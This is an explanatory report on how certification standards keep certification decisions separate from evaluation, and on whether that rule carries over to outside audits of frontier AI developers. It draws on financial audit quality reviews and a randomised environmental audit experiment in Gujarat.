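# Independence of certification decisions from evaluation in audits of frontier AI

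## What are evaluation, certification and accreditation?

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or person meets a set of written requirements. Under international standards, one person or team within that body carries out the evaluation, which means gathering and testing the evidence. Someone who took no part in the evaluation then makes the certification decision, which is whether to grant, refuse, keep, suspend or withdraw the certificate. This separation guards against what auditors call the self-review threat, the risk that people judge their own work too kindly.

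Certifiers developed these practices for manufactured goods. Outside organisations now also audit the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. It is unclear how much of the rule's value carries over to these audits, because the company often chooses and pays the auditor and supplies the model, the access and much of the test data.

### The steps, from a sample to a certificate

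Specialists call the wider field conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish its standards. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) contains the field's shared vocabulary and defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a technical specification. It can be detailed, such as a limit on surface temperature, or as general as "safe to use". An assessment that finds a product falls short is still a conformity assessment.

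The work begins with *selection*, in which the assessors plan what to examine and take samples. In *determination*, they establish the facts by testing, inspection or audit. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for bodies that certify products (numbered 17065), groups these two steps as "evaluation". In the next step, *review*, someone considers whether the earlier steps were suitable and sufficient and what their results show. The *decision* is a conclusion about whether the evidence demonstrates that the product meets the requirements. If it does, the body issues a *statement*, usually a certificate or a mark. Many schemes add *surveillance*, which repeats some of the steps at intervals to keep the statement valid.

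For example, BSI (the British Standards Institution) tests and certifies smoke alarms for its Kitemark, a quality mark that manufacturers may print on their products. The manufacturer first sends a full description of the alarm and its technical documents. A certification manager reads them, designs a programme of tests and sends back a quotation listing the fees and the samples the laboratory will need. BSI then tests the samples against the standard for that type of alarm and assesses how the factory controls quality. If an alarm fails a test, the manufacturer modifies and resubmits it, and the programme continues.

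When the tests are over, the certification staff check the test report against both the product standard and the schedule of tests. This can reveal scheduled tests that nobody ran, as well as tests the standard requires that were left off the schedule. The staff then review and close the technical file, and the Head of Product Certification signs the certificate. After that, BSI visits the factory from time to time and tests more alarms, taken where possible from stock or the end of the production line on the day of the visit.

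Most of the work in this example is testing. However, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of new guidelines for certification schemes (numbered 17067), states that "the decision is the defining activity of conformity assessment". The draft allows one person to do the review and make the decision at the same time, so the separation that matters here is between the evaluation and the review and decision that follow it.

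### Laboratory, certification body, accreditation body, scheme owner

A testing laboratory takes measurements and reports the results. A certification body is responsible for the whole certification process and issues the certificate. The two can be departments of one organisation, as they are at BSI, or separate organisations in different countries.

The international system for electrical goods shows how separate evaluation and certification can be. IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) describes its scheme, in which a manufacturer applies to a national certification body, which assigns a laboratory to do the tests. The certification body reviews and validates the laboratory's report and issues a test certificate. The manufacturer can then send both documents to certification bodies abroad, which make an administrative check and grant their own national marks, normally without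 retesting. More than 50 countries accept such reports, according to BSI's *Electrical Appliance Testing and Certification Guide* (2025). The certifiers abroad can rely on evidence they neither gathered nor ordered, IECEE explains, because members of the system assess the competence of one another's laboratories and certifiers.

The more usual source of such confidence is accreditation. An accreditation body examines the certifiers and laboratories, not the smoke alarm. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes accreditation as an assessment of whether organisations can do certification, testing or inspection competently, impartially and consistently. In Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this. Accreditation bodies elsewhere may draw their authority from government, contracts or market acceptance. Two organisations used to handle accreditation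 internationally, one for certification and one for laboratories. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* records that the organisation of that name took over both roles on 1 January 2026.

The scheme owner is the organisation that writes and maintains the rules of a certification scheme, including what the certifier certifies, against which requirements and by which steps. The owner may be a government authority, a trade association, a group of certifiers or the certification body itself. Under ISO/IEC's draft guidelines, the scheme should specify whether a certifier may rely on test results from before the assessment began, and how far a product may change before it needs a new assessment. Both points are harder to settle when the product is an AI model that its developer has already tested and will soon update.

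### First, second and third parties

A maker that tests its own smoke alarm carries out a first-party assessment and can issue a declaration based on it. A landlord who tests alarms before buying them carries out a second-party assessment, on behalf of users. BSI is a third party because it is independent of the maker and has no interest in the alarm as a user. Under ISO/IEC 17000, only a third party's statement counts as certification.

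Whether work is first-, second- or third-party depends on control. An outside consultant who runs a company's internal audits under the company's control is still doing first-party work. A certifier can take payment from the manufacturer and still be a third party. ISO/IEC 17000 warns against confusing the three categories with the parties to a contract, and ISO/IEC 17065 lists paying fees among the things a client must do to obtain and keep certification. Sources classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC 17000 counts those that enforce consumer protection law as second parties, since they represent users, while NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, an introduction by the US standards institute, puts government in a separate category.

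*Independence* is freedom from someone else's control or authority, while *impartiality* is objectivity about the outcome. An independent certifier may still not be impartial, for example because it hopes that a good customer passes.

### What a certificate can cover

Product certification concerns the product itself, but its coverage depends on the scheme. In the simplest schemes, the certifier tests one or more samples and certifies the type, but the certification does not cover units the factory makes later. More demanding schemes also take samples from the factory, shops or both, and check production.

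Management-system certification concerns how an organisation runs its processes, not whether its products meet a standard. The best-known standards are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. ISO/IEC's draft guidelines give the example of a scheme in which a certifier certifies a manufacturer's environmental management system, while the manufacturer itself declares that the product contains enough recycled material. A buyer who saw only the word "certified" could easily think the certifier had confirmed the recycled content.

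Certification of persons concerns competence, such as the ability to analyse how a certain kind of production machinery is working. Bodies that certify people have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17024, *Conformity assessment* (2026), now in its third edition. In 2025 the UK government concluded that working towards professional certification or registration was the most promising early step for people who assess AI systems, and that the market was not yet mature enough for their firms to be accredited.

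### Certificates, attestations and test reports

A company that handles other firms' data may commission a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report from an accountant. The report is an attestation, in which an independent practitioner gives an opinion on the company's controls under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Customers often call such a company "SOC certified", which *SOC Examination* (Zaller, 2015), written for the audit firm Schellman, explains is a mistake. An ISO certification, by contrast, determines whether a management system conforms to a particular standard.

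*AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* summarises the American standard for an examination, the fullest form of this work. The practitioner aims to obtain reasonable assurance that the subject matter is free from material misstatement, and to express an opinion on it in a written report. *Reasonable assurance* is a high level of confidence, short of certainty. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes two other levels of service, the review and the agreed-upon procedures engagement. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of checks settled beforehand.

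Accounting and certification use some of the same terms differently. In accounting, a "review" is a kind of engagement, whereas in certification it is a check on evidence that other people gathered. "Attestation" in ISO/IEC 17000 means issuing any statement of conformity, including a certificate. The accounting sense of "attestation" is more useful in discussions of AI audits because it distinguishes an opinion from a certificate.

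A test report covers less than either, because it contains results only for the items that the laboratory tested. It may state whether those items passed, or it may give only the measurements. A certificate can cover the whole product, including alarms that no laboratory has tested. Somebody has to judge that the results justify this wider statement, and that judgement is the certification decision. In these terms, a published account of how an AI model scored on a set of dangerous tasks is a test report, however independent the testers were.

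### What an outsider can examine at a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Statutes tend to define the term more precisely, by the computing power used to train a model and sometimes by the company's revenue.

An outside party may examine several things in an audit of frontier AI, including the model itself. A model evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. People in AI usually shorten the term to "evaluation", which is easily confused with the certifier's term. A model evaluation can be one piece of evidence within an evaluation in the certifier's sense.

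The outsider may also test a safeguard, such as a filter that stops a model from helping with a weapon, by trying to get round it. Another option is to assess the developer's safety framework, the document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and what it will do if a model has them. Finally, the outsider may examine the company's processes, including who approves a release, how staff report incidents, and whether anyone follows the framework when a launch date is close.

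The model and its safeguards resemble the smoke alarm, and the processes resemble the factory's quality system. The safety framework fits less well because it can be either the object of an audit or the requirement, so two audits of "the safety framework" may have very little in common. An auditor can check whether the framework is adequate, which takes an outside requirement to measure it against. Or the auditor can check whether the company follows the framework, in which case the company wrote the requirement itself.

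*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults, can itself mean either searching for unforeseen harms or checking one safeguard. The search needs a broad group of testers who are free to choose their methods, while the check may go better with specialists and a fixed protocol. The difference matters for certification because, in ISO/IEC 17000, an audit's requirements are defined before it begins. An open-ended search may find the most important fault in a model without giving a certifier any requirements to certify the model against.

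Bogen also treats independence as a matter of degree, which depends partly on whether the developer controls which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask and what the assessor may publish. Assessors may need access to the model, its training data or records of how the company governs it. The UK government reports that companies can be unwilling to share these because they want to protect commercial secrets or fear exposing their systems to attack. BSI can test a smoke alarm itself, whereas an AI auditor often has only the access that the developer grants and may have to work from the developer's own test results.

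A separate decision-maker who did not run the tests has no work of their own to defend. But that person decides from a file, and in an audit of a frontier AI developer, much of the file may come from the developer itself. Any certificate for such a company or its models therefore raises questions about both who makes the decision and who supplies the evidence.

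## What exactly do the certification standards require to be kept apart?

The international standards require each certificate to be decided on by someone who did not evaluate the product. If one employee evaluates a smoke alarm, a colleague may decide on its certificate, and the two may swap roles for the next alarm.

ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. Those that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains much the same rule. Both standards also have broader impartiality requirements, on matters such as what the certifier's sister companies sell and what other work its staff do.

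### The rule since 1996

The rule that whoever evaluates a product must not also decide on its certification is at least thirty years old. Guide 65, written for product certifiers (ISO, 1996), required that each certification decision be "taken by a person(s) different from those who carried out the evaluation". This was one of many rules on how a certification body should organise itself. The guide had no separate clause on review between those on the evaluation report and the certification decision.

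ISO/IEC 17065 replaced Guide 65 in 2012. Among the main changes, ISO (2012) lists a process based on the steps in ISO/IEC 17000 and better safeguards for impartiality. Review became a separate step that the evaluators may not carry out. Guide 65 barred the people who carried out the evaluation from making the certification decision, and ISO/IEC 17065 extended this to anyone "involved in the process for evaluation".

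ISO confirmed the 2012 edition in 2024 but now lists it as due for revision. ISO (2025) first put a short amendment to a vote, which closed in October 2025. The responsible committee then chose to publish a complete new edition instead, according to a Japanese Standards Association briefing, *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (JSA, 2026). The briefing lists the changes as newer vocabulary, updated references and a replacement for clause 8.8, which concerns the certifier's own internal management.

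The revision of ISO/IEC 17065 looks likely to keep the roles separate. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, issued the final draft in August, and its contents list still puts evaluation, review and decision in separate clauses (7.4, 7.5 and 7.6). The European public enquiry on the draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), ran until 12 October 2026.

### Evaluation, review and decision

IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014), which the IEC's certification systems share, reproduces the requirements of ISO/IEC 17065 clause by clause. Clause 7.4, on evaluation, requires the certification body to draw up a plan and assign staff to each task it performs itself. The body may use results from before the client applied only if it takes responsibility for them.

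The body must tell the client about every requirement that the product does not meet, each of which is called a nonconformity. If the client wants to continue, the body explains what further work is needed to confirm that the faults have been corrected, and the evaluators carry it out. The body must document all the results before the review begins, and this record may include an opinion on whether the product meets the requirements. The decision-maker may therefore receive a file showing that the client has already corrected the faults and that the evaluators have given a favourable opinion.

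Clause 7.5 requires at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to review all the information and results. The reviewer must write down a recommendation for the decision, unless they review the file and make the decision at the same time.

Clause 7.6 also assigns the decision to at least one person, or a group such as a committee, who took no part in the evaluation. They must consider everything related to the evaluation and the review, as well as "any other relevant information". A note to the clause confirms that one person may both review and decide, so two people are enough for a certificate.

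The clauses do not specify how much involvement disqualifies someone. Since clause 7.4 includes planning the evaluation, a person who only wrote the plan appears to have taken part in the evaluation. On this reading, the BSI manager who designs the tests for a smoke alarm should leave the later check of the test report to colleagues, because that check could reveal a gap in the manager's plan.

If the body refuses a certificate, it must give the client its reasons. The client can then ask to resume the process from the evaluation stage. If the body grants the certificate, an authorised person, who need not be the decision-maker, signs it. The certificate cannot be dated before the decision.

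The same separation applies after the certificate is issued. An inspector who finds a fault during a factory visit cannot withdraw the certificate on their own, because withdrawal requires a new certification decision. When the product or the requirements change, the certification body considers whether it needs a new evaluation, review or decision. If it leaves out any of these, it must record why.

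### Who may take the decision

The certification body must keep responsibility and authority for its decisions. It must also employ the decision-maker or have a contract with them, either directly or through an organisation it controls. Control can mean owning more than half of the other organisation, holding a majority on its board, or having documented authority over it within the same corporate group.

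The certification body has to control the other organisation. An employee of the body's subsidiary can make the decision on its behalf, but an employee of its parent company generally cannot, unless the body has documented authority over the parent. This partly protects the decision from the body's owners, although they may still appoint the people who run the body.

The certification body may outsource evaluation. For example, it can send a smoke alarm to an outside laboratory, provided that the laboratory meets the relevant standard and the body takes responsibility for the work. The certification standard makes no such allowance for the decision, probably because a certificate is the body's own statement, for which it is legally responsible. If another company decided, the body would be answering for that company's judgement.

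The certification body can still use an outside expert, because engaging external people under contract is not outsourcing, according to a note in the standard. A freelance engineer can make the decision under a contract with the body, but the body could not hand that decision to the engineer's consulting firm.

Members of a decision committee need no such contract. The body must have formal rules for appointing members and running the committee, and it keeps the power to remove members. The committee must be free from commercial, financial and other pressures that might influence its decisions.

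European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, has published answers to practical questions about these rules. It describes them as the consensus view of its certification committee. The answers are for information, and an earlier collection, *EA/CC FAQs* (2018), warns readers not to treat them as official guidance. But they show how the organisations that inspect certifiers understand the standards.

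One of these answers, European Accreditation's *Question 50.7 Committee members / CAB’s personnel* (2025), concerns committee members who have no contract. They must still commit in writing to the certifier's rules, declare their links to the companies concerned and reveal any conflict of interest. European Accreditation says the certifier cannot replace these declarations by removing clients' names from the files. This seems sensible, since an expert could often recognise a product from its technical description.

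### Can certified clients sit on the committee?

In 2021 European Accreditation considered a question about a certifier that wanted a balance of interests on its decision committee, so it included several interested parties, some of them companies that already held its certificates. Clause 4.2.8 of ISO/IEC 17065 bars the staff of a separate company that makes the certified product from taking part in the review or the decision. The questioner saw a contradiction, reasoning that committees either could not make decisions at all or had to leave out clients and lose their balance.

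European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021) allows a committee to make certification decisions but bars clients and other parties eligible for certification from sitting on it. The committee's members must be competent and impartial, and must have taken no part in evaluating the product. They do not need to represent a balance of interests, which is required only of the separate mechanism that oversees the certifier's impartiality.

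The confusion may have come from the older rule. Guide 65 also required committees to be free from commercial pressure, but it added that a committee with balanced interests would satisfy this requirement. ISO/IEC 17065 kept the requirement for decision committees but dropped the provision about balanced interests. A certifier that had set up its committee under Guide 65 could easily have believed it still needed clients on it.

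European Accreditation's reading makes it harder to staff a decision committee in a small industry. Many of the people who understand frontier AI models work for the companies that make them. Under this reading, a certifier of such models could not let employees of one developer vote on another developer's certificate, even if their own employer had never applied for one.

### Related companies and consultants

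The rule on evaluators would achieve little if the decision-maker had helped design the product. ISO/IEC 17065 therefore bars a certification body, the rest of its legal entity and any organisation it controls from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining the products it certifies. They also may not offer consultancy to the certification body's clients. The body may still explain a finding or clarify a requirement.

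Under this rule, an AI safety firm that helped a developer design a model's safeguards could not certify that model, even if it assigned different employees to the two jobs, because the prohibition covers the whole firm.

The standard has looser rules for separate companies that have a relationship with the certifier. A sister company may make the certified product or provide consultancy, but the certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers may not take part in that company's activities. The sister company's staff also may not help to manage the certifier, review its evaluations or make its certification decisions. The certifier must also make sure that the relationship does not compromise its impartiality.

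This clause does not cover evaluators. Their impartiality requirements come from other standards, which depend on whether they test, inspect or audit.

The standard also covers people who change jobs. Someone who provided consultancy on a product may not review its evaluation or decide on its certificate for a set period afterwards. The certifier or the certification scheme sets the length of that period, and two years is common, according to the standard.

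Management-system certification has a similar two-year period, and European Accreditation clarified whom it covers. Several certifiers used auditors on individual contracts, most of whom also worked as consultants. One national accreditation body had let these certifiers audit the consultants' clients if they took precautions, such as sending a different auditor. It argued that the two-year period applied to consulting organisations, not individuals. European Accreditation disagreed for individuals who have their own consulting company, and said the certifier should wait two years or take a similar precaution.

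### The mechanism for safeguarding impartiality

ISO/IEC 17065 also requires outside scrutiny of the certifier as a whole, through what it calls a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality. This can be a committee set up by one or more certifiers or by the owner of the certification scheme, or it can be a government authority. The committee or authority advises on the certifier's policies and on any tendency to let commercial considerations affect its work.

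No single interest may dominate the review of whether a certifier treats companies fairly. All the certifier's own people, including outside contractors, count as one interest. Clients may take part in this review, so European Accreditation could exclude them from the decision committee without shutting them out altogether. A smoke alarm manufacturer, for example, can comment on its certifier's fairness but cannot vote on anyone's certificate.

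A2LA, an American accreditation body, gives the example of a certifier that charges clients extra for a faster decision. Members of the mechanism could examine the fee and conclude that the arrangement does not protect impartiality. A2LA also explains that if two of the certifier's staff sit with one representative of the scheme owner, each staff member's input can have half the weight to balance the unequal numbers.

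One person is unlikely to be enough to serve as a certification body's mechanism for impartiality. In European Accreditation's *Question 43.9 ISO/IEC 17065 Cl. 5.2.1 Person Mechanism for Impartiality* (2022), the committee rejected the idea that one person could represent several important parties, even with authority from all of them.

The mechanism must have access to all the information it needs. If the certifier's top management ignores its advice, the mechanism has the right to act independently, for example by informing the accreditation body or the authorities. It must still keep clients' information confidential, which limits what it can tell the public.

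Most of this work concerns policies and patterns of behaviour. The standard allows the mechanism to take part in certification decisions if this does not compromise its main role, but does not require it to examine any particular certificate. A poor decision could therefore go unnoticed if the certifier's general conduct looked sound.

### Management systems, including those for AI

Clause 9.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the people or committees who make certification decisions to be different from those who carried out the audits. The rule on who employs the decision-makers is also close to the one for products. European Accreditation's *Question 33.7 Organisational Control* (2017) quotes the rule as requiring them to be employed by, or have a legally enforceable arrangement with, the certification body or an organisation it controls. Committee members are exempt, as they are under the product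 rule.

ISO (2015) explains the reasoning behind the impartiality rules in a set of principles at the start of ISO/IEC 17021-1. It names four kinds of threat:

- *Self-interest* is the danger that a person or body acts for its own benefit, particularly financial benefit.
- *Self-review* would arise, in ISO's example, if a certifier audited a management system on which it had given advice.
- *Familiarity* means trusting someone too much instead of looking for evidence.
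- *Intimidation* is the feeling of being under open or hidden pressure, such as a threat of replacement.

A separate decision-maker should help most with self-review, and also with familiarity, since that person need not have spent days with the client's staff. The separation protects less against self-interest, because the auditor and the decision-maker both work for the certifier, which has a reason to grant the certificate if it may lose money by refusing.

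ISO acknowledges in one of the standard's principles that certification bodies get their revenue from the clients they certify and that this is a potential threat to impartiality. The standard allows this arrangement but requires the certifier to identify threats to its impartiality, show how it removes or reduces them, and document the remaining risk. Top management then decides whether that risk is acceptable.

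Some relationships are unacceptable whatever precautions the certifier takes. For example, ISO says a certification body must refuse to certify its own wholly owned subsidiary.

The certifier must also consult interested parties about its impartiality, and no single interest may dominate the consultation. European Accreditation (2025) noted that ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no competence requirements for members of an impartiality committee, and that an accreditation body can insist only that the consultation be effective and balanced.

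AI companies can obtain management-system certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its development or use of AI. According to JSA, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements since 2025 for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The general standard requires the people who decide on certification to be separate from the auditors, so this rule applies to certifiers of AI management systems as well as certifiers of quality systems.

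Because such a certificate covers the company's processes and not its models, the decision-maker may never see the results of a model evaluation.

JSA also describes work on ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing schemes to assess AI systems themselves. The drafters are building on the general guidelines for certification schemes, which allow a scheme to combine several methods. They want such combinations because AI systems keep learning and changing, so product certification alone may not be enough. A scheme could combine an audit of the developer with tests of the model, and its rules would need to specify which decision covers the developer and which covers the model.

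Accreditation bodies, which check whether certifiers separate evaluation from decision, follow a similar rule themselves. According to European Accreditation, the people who decide whether to accredit a certifier are different from those who assessed it.

### What the rule still allows

The separation does not extend to the certification body's management. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the body to identify who has overall authority for evaluation, review, decisions and finances, among other things, but does not require these to be different people. The director of a small certifier could be responsible for the evaluators, the decision-makers and the company's income.

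Guide 65 was even more explicit. It required a management with overall responsibility for all of these functions, evidently to make someone accountable for the whole process. But a decision-maker may then report to the same manager who negotiated the client's contract and wants to keep it.

The rule in clause 7.6 also allows two colleagues to regularly decide on each other's evaluations, because neither would have been involved in the evaluation they were judging. But an engineer who rejects a colleague's work may expect the same treatment in return, and both may become reluctant to object. The certifier would have to deal with this under its general duty to identify risks to impartiality.

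The rule also allows the client to pay the certification body. IECEx includes the general requirement that a certification body not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. The body must also describe, on request, how it obtains financial support and what fees it charges. These provisions make the financial relationship easier to examine, but the client can still take its business elsewhere.

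Decision-makers also depend heavily on the evaluators' file. The standard does not require them to visit the factory, handle the product or repeat a test. They can ask questions and use information from other sources, such as complaints or regulators, but the evaluators choose most of what the file contains and how to describe it.

A careful reviewer can still spot a missing test or a result that does not support the evaluators' conclusion. A false measurement is much harder to detect if it looks plausible and agrees with the rest of the file. Someone who was in the laboratory might have noticed faulty equipment or an unusual sample, but the rule excludes that person from the decision if they helped with the evaluation.

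The evaluators do not have to be independent of the client. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certifier to outsource evaluation to a "non-independent" body, and gives the client's own laboratory as an example. The certifier must then manage the work in a way that provides confidence in the results, and keep records that justify this confidence. The text of Guide 65 was stricter, since it required that a subcontractor not be involved in designing or making the product in a way that would compromise impartiality.

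A manufacturer's employees could therefore test the manufacturer's smoke alarm under the certifier's supervision, and someone at the certifier who took no part in the tests could grant the certificate. This would satisfy the rule on separate decisions. Whether the certificate deserved any trust would depend on how closely the certifier had supervised the tests.

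## Does separating the decision from the evaluation make audits more reliable?

Nobody appears to have tested the rule directly by comparing certificates granted by the evaluators with certificates granted by someone else. The nearest evidence comes from financial auditing, where a second auditor must approve the first one's work, and from studies of inspectors whose clients choose and pay them. Second auditors probably catch some errors, but they also miss many. Changes to how auditors are chosen, paid and checked have had large effects.

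### The reasons for the rule

The rule guards mainly against the self-review threat. An engineer who had passed a smoke alarm, for example, could not refuse the certificate without admitting that their tests were poor. People also tend to read new evidence as agreeing with a judgement they have already reached, even when they have no pride at stake. The engineer who wrote "pass" may dismiss an odd measurement as noise when a colleague who has not made up their mind might see a fault.

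Evaluators may also grow too familiar with the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) mentions an argument by Max Bazerman and others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

A decision-maker who has never met the client avoids this problem but may know the evaluator well. According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people tend to reach the conclusions they want to reach. *Are Engagement Quality Reviews Really Objective?* (2011) applies this theory to financial auditing and predicts that a reviewer with administrative, economic or social ties to the auditor in charge will be more willing to accept that auditor's decisions. In a small certification body, almost everyone has such ties to the evaluator.

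The last reason for the rule is that a second person can catch mistakes the first one missed, even when neither is biased. If an evaluator misses one fault in five, and a reviewer independently misses one in five, together they miss one in twenty-five. The reviewer adds most when they are good at noticing different things from the evaluator. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, combined the results of auditors who had worked alone. Managers found more conceptual errors, while the seniors, who rank below them, found more mechanical ones.

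However, the calculation assumes that the reviewer can see the fault, which is unlikely if the file contains a plausible false measurement. Evaluators may also take more care because they know a colleague will read their work, or less because they expect the colleague to catch their mistakes.

### The second auditor in financial auditing

When an accounting firm audits a listed company, an engagement partner leads the team and is responsible for its opinion on the company's accounts. In the United States, a second auditor must approve the report before the client may use it, a step called the engagement quality review. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, sets the rules for this review in *AS 1220*. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026.

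The PCAOB staff's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) describes how a quality reviewer checks an audit. The reviewer discusses the team's significant judgements with the engagement partner and other team members, and reads the documents behind those judgements. The reviewer may approve the report only if they know of no significant deficiency, such as a lack of evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. The reviewer can be another partner in the same firm or a qualified outsider, but may not take over any of the team's work or have led either of the previous two audits.

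This resembles a certification decision, since in both cases someone outside the team judges a file the team compiled. AICPA, the American accountants' institute, adds in its standard that the quality reviewer need not obtain evidence and is not expected to judge whether the entire engagement followed the rules.

Quality reviewers differ from certification decision-makers mainly in authority. A quality reviewer can only block the report, and the engagement partner stays responsible for the audit, whereas a certification decision-maker makes the decision. Reviewers have more at stake in China, where a review partner signs the report alongside the engagement partner and bears equal legal responsibility if the audit fails, according to *Relative Influences of Review and Engagement Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* (2021).

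### What quality reviewers miss

PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of audits after the firms issue their reports. The most widely used measure of a firm's performance is the share of these audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the combined rate for the four largest firms at 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Every audit requires a quality review, so a reviewer should have approved nearly all of these reports.

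The inspectors do not choose a representative sample, so the rates may not hold for audits in general. The recent fall is also hard to interpret. The blog post puts the odds of such a drop arising by chance between 2024 and 2025 at 1 in 14,000, but its author doubts that all four firms improved so quickly. The US securities regulator had replaced all but one member of the board and cut its budget, and the author speculates that the new board may have removed findings its staff proposed. Even if that is wrong, the number of recorded errors depends partly on how hard inspectors look and what they are allowed to publish.

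According to the 2023 staff report, the share of inspected firms with at least one criticism of their quality reviews rose from 37% in 2020 to 42% in 2022. In 82% of these criticisms from 2021 and 2022, reviewers had missed deficiencies that the inspectors later found, including in how teams responded to the risk of fraud. Only 5% concerned audits without the required quality reviewer. The board had made a similar complaint a decade earlier, when Journal of Accountancy reported that firms' methods generally met the standard but that reviewers should have caught a number of the deficiencies.

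Some of the causes are mundane. In a case from June 2023, the board found that a firm had not kept its partners' workloads manageable enough for them to review properly. In another, from December 2022, a reviewer had carried out audit procedures and prepared working papers on two audits, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

All these figures count errors that quality reviewers missed. When a reviewer spots a problem and the team fixes it before the report goes out, the inspectors find nothing wrong, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of errors reviewers catch.

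For *Engagement Quality Review* (PCAOB, 2018), PCAOB staff compared audits from before and after the current standard took effect. Reviewers had become involved earlier in the audit, and there was some evidence that audits had improved, though the staff said this evidence was not causal. They also found that the extra hours were very small compared with the total hours of an average audit, so even a modest improvement might justify the cost.

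In one experiment, Vicky Hoffman and Michele Frank gave nearly 120 managers at the four largest accounting firms a hypothetical audit and asked whether they agreed with the team's conclusion about a $1.2 million inventory writedown. According to Compliance Week, reviewers who knew of no ill feeling on the audit manager's part judged in line with the evidence. Those who knew of ill feeling seem to have had more trouble doing so. Compliance Week also reports that reviewers may give a team the benefit of the doubt even when they try not to. If so, decision-makers may judge better when they know less about the people involved.

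Reviewers may also trust their own judgement too much. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, a 2005 study, found that auditors who check working papers within a team were overconfident about which errors were present.

Field studies are scarce, partly because firms keep data on reviewers' hours confidential. South Korea is an exception. *CEO Turnover and the Engagement Quality Reviewer’s Audit Effort* found that reviewers there spent more hours on companies that had changed their chief executive. Song and Kim (2021), in *The relation between engagement quality control review hours and auditor changes*, found that review hours were higher before a company changed its auditor. Strict reviews may drive clients away, or reviewers may spend longer on clients already in difficulty. In the second case, careful review would look worse than it is, because the most thoroughly reviewed audits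 would also be the riskiest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors' circumstances affect their reports comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which measures pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

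The system's rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

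The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
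- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, which showed how badly that system had worked. The legal limit for particulate matter from boiler chimneys, one of the pollutants, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. On their visits, the colleges found only 19% of plants in that narrow range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

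Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the fall. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of the particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

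About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator issued a closure warning or had a plant's utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face either penalty after an honest audit.

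The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution did jump in the treatment group when pay for accuracy began, which is some evidence that this change mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if a central fund pays the fee. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can simply keep the money. Two years may also have been too short to see whether the back-checkers would start to collude with the auditors.

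None of the four changes affected who made the decision. There was no certificate to grant, and the regulator decided on penalties in both groups. So the plants under the old system already had a decision-maker who had not evaluated them, and auditors still filed false reports about them.

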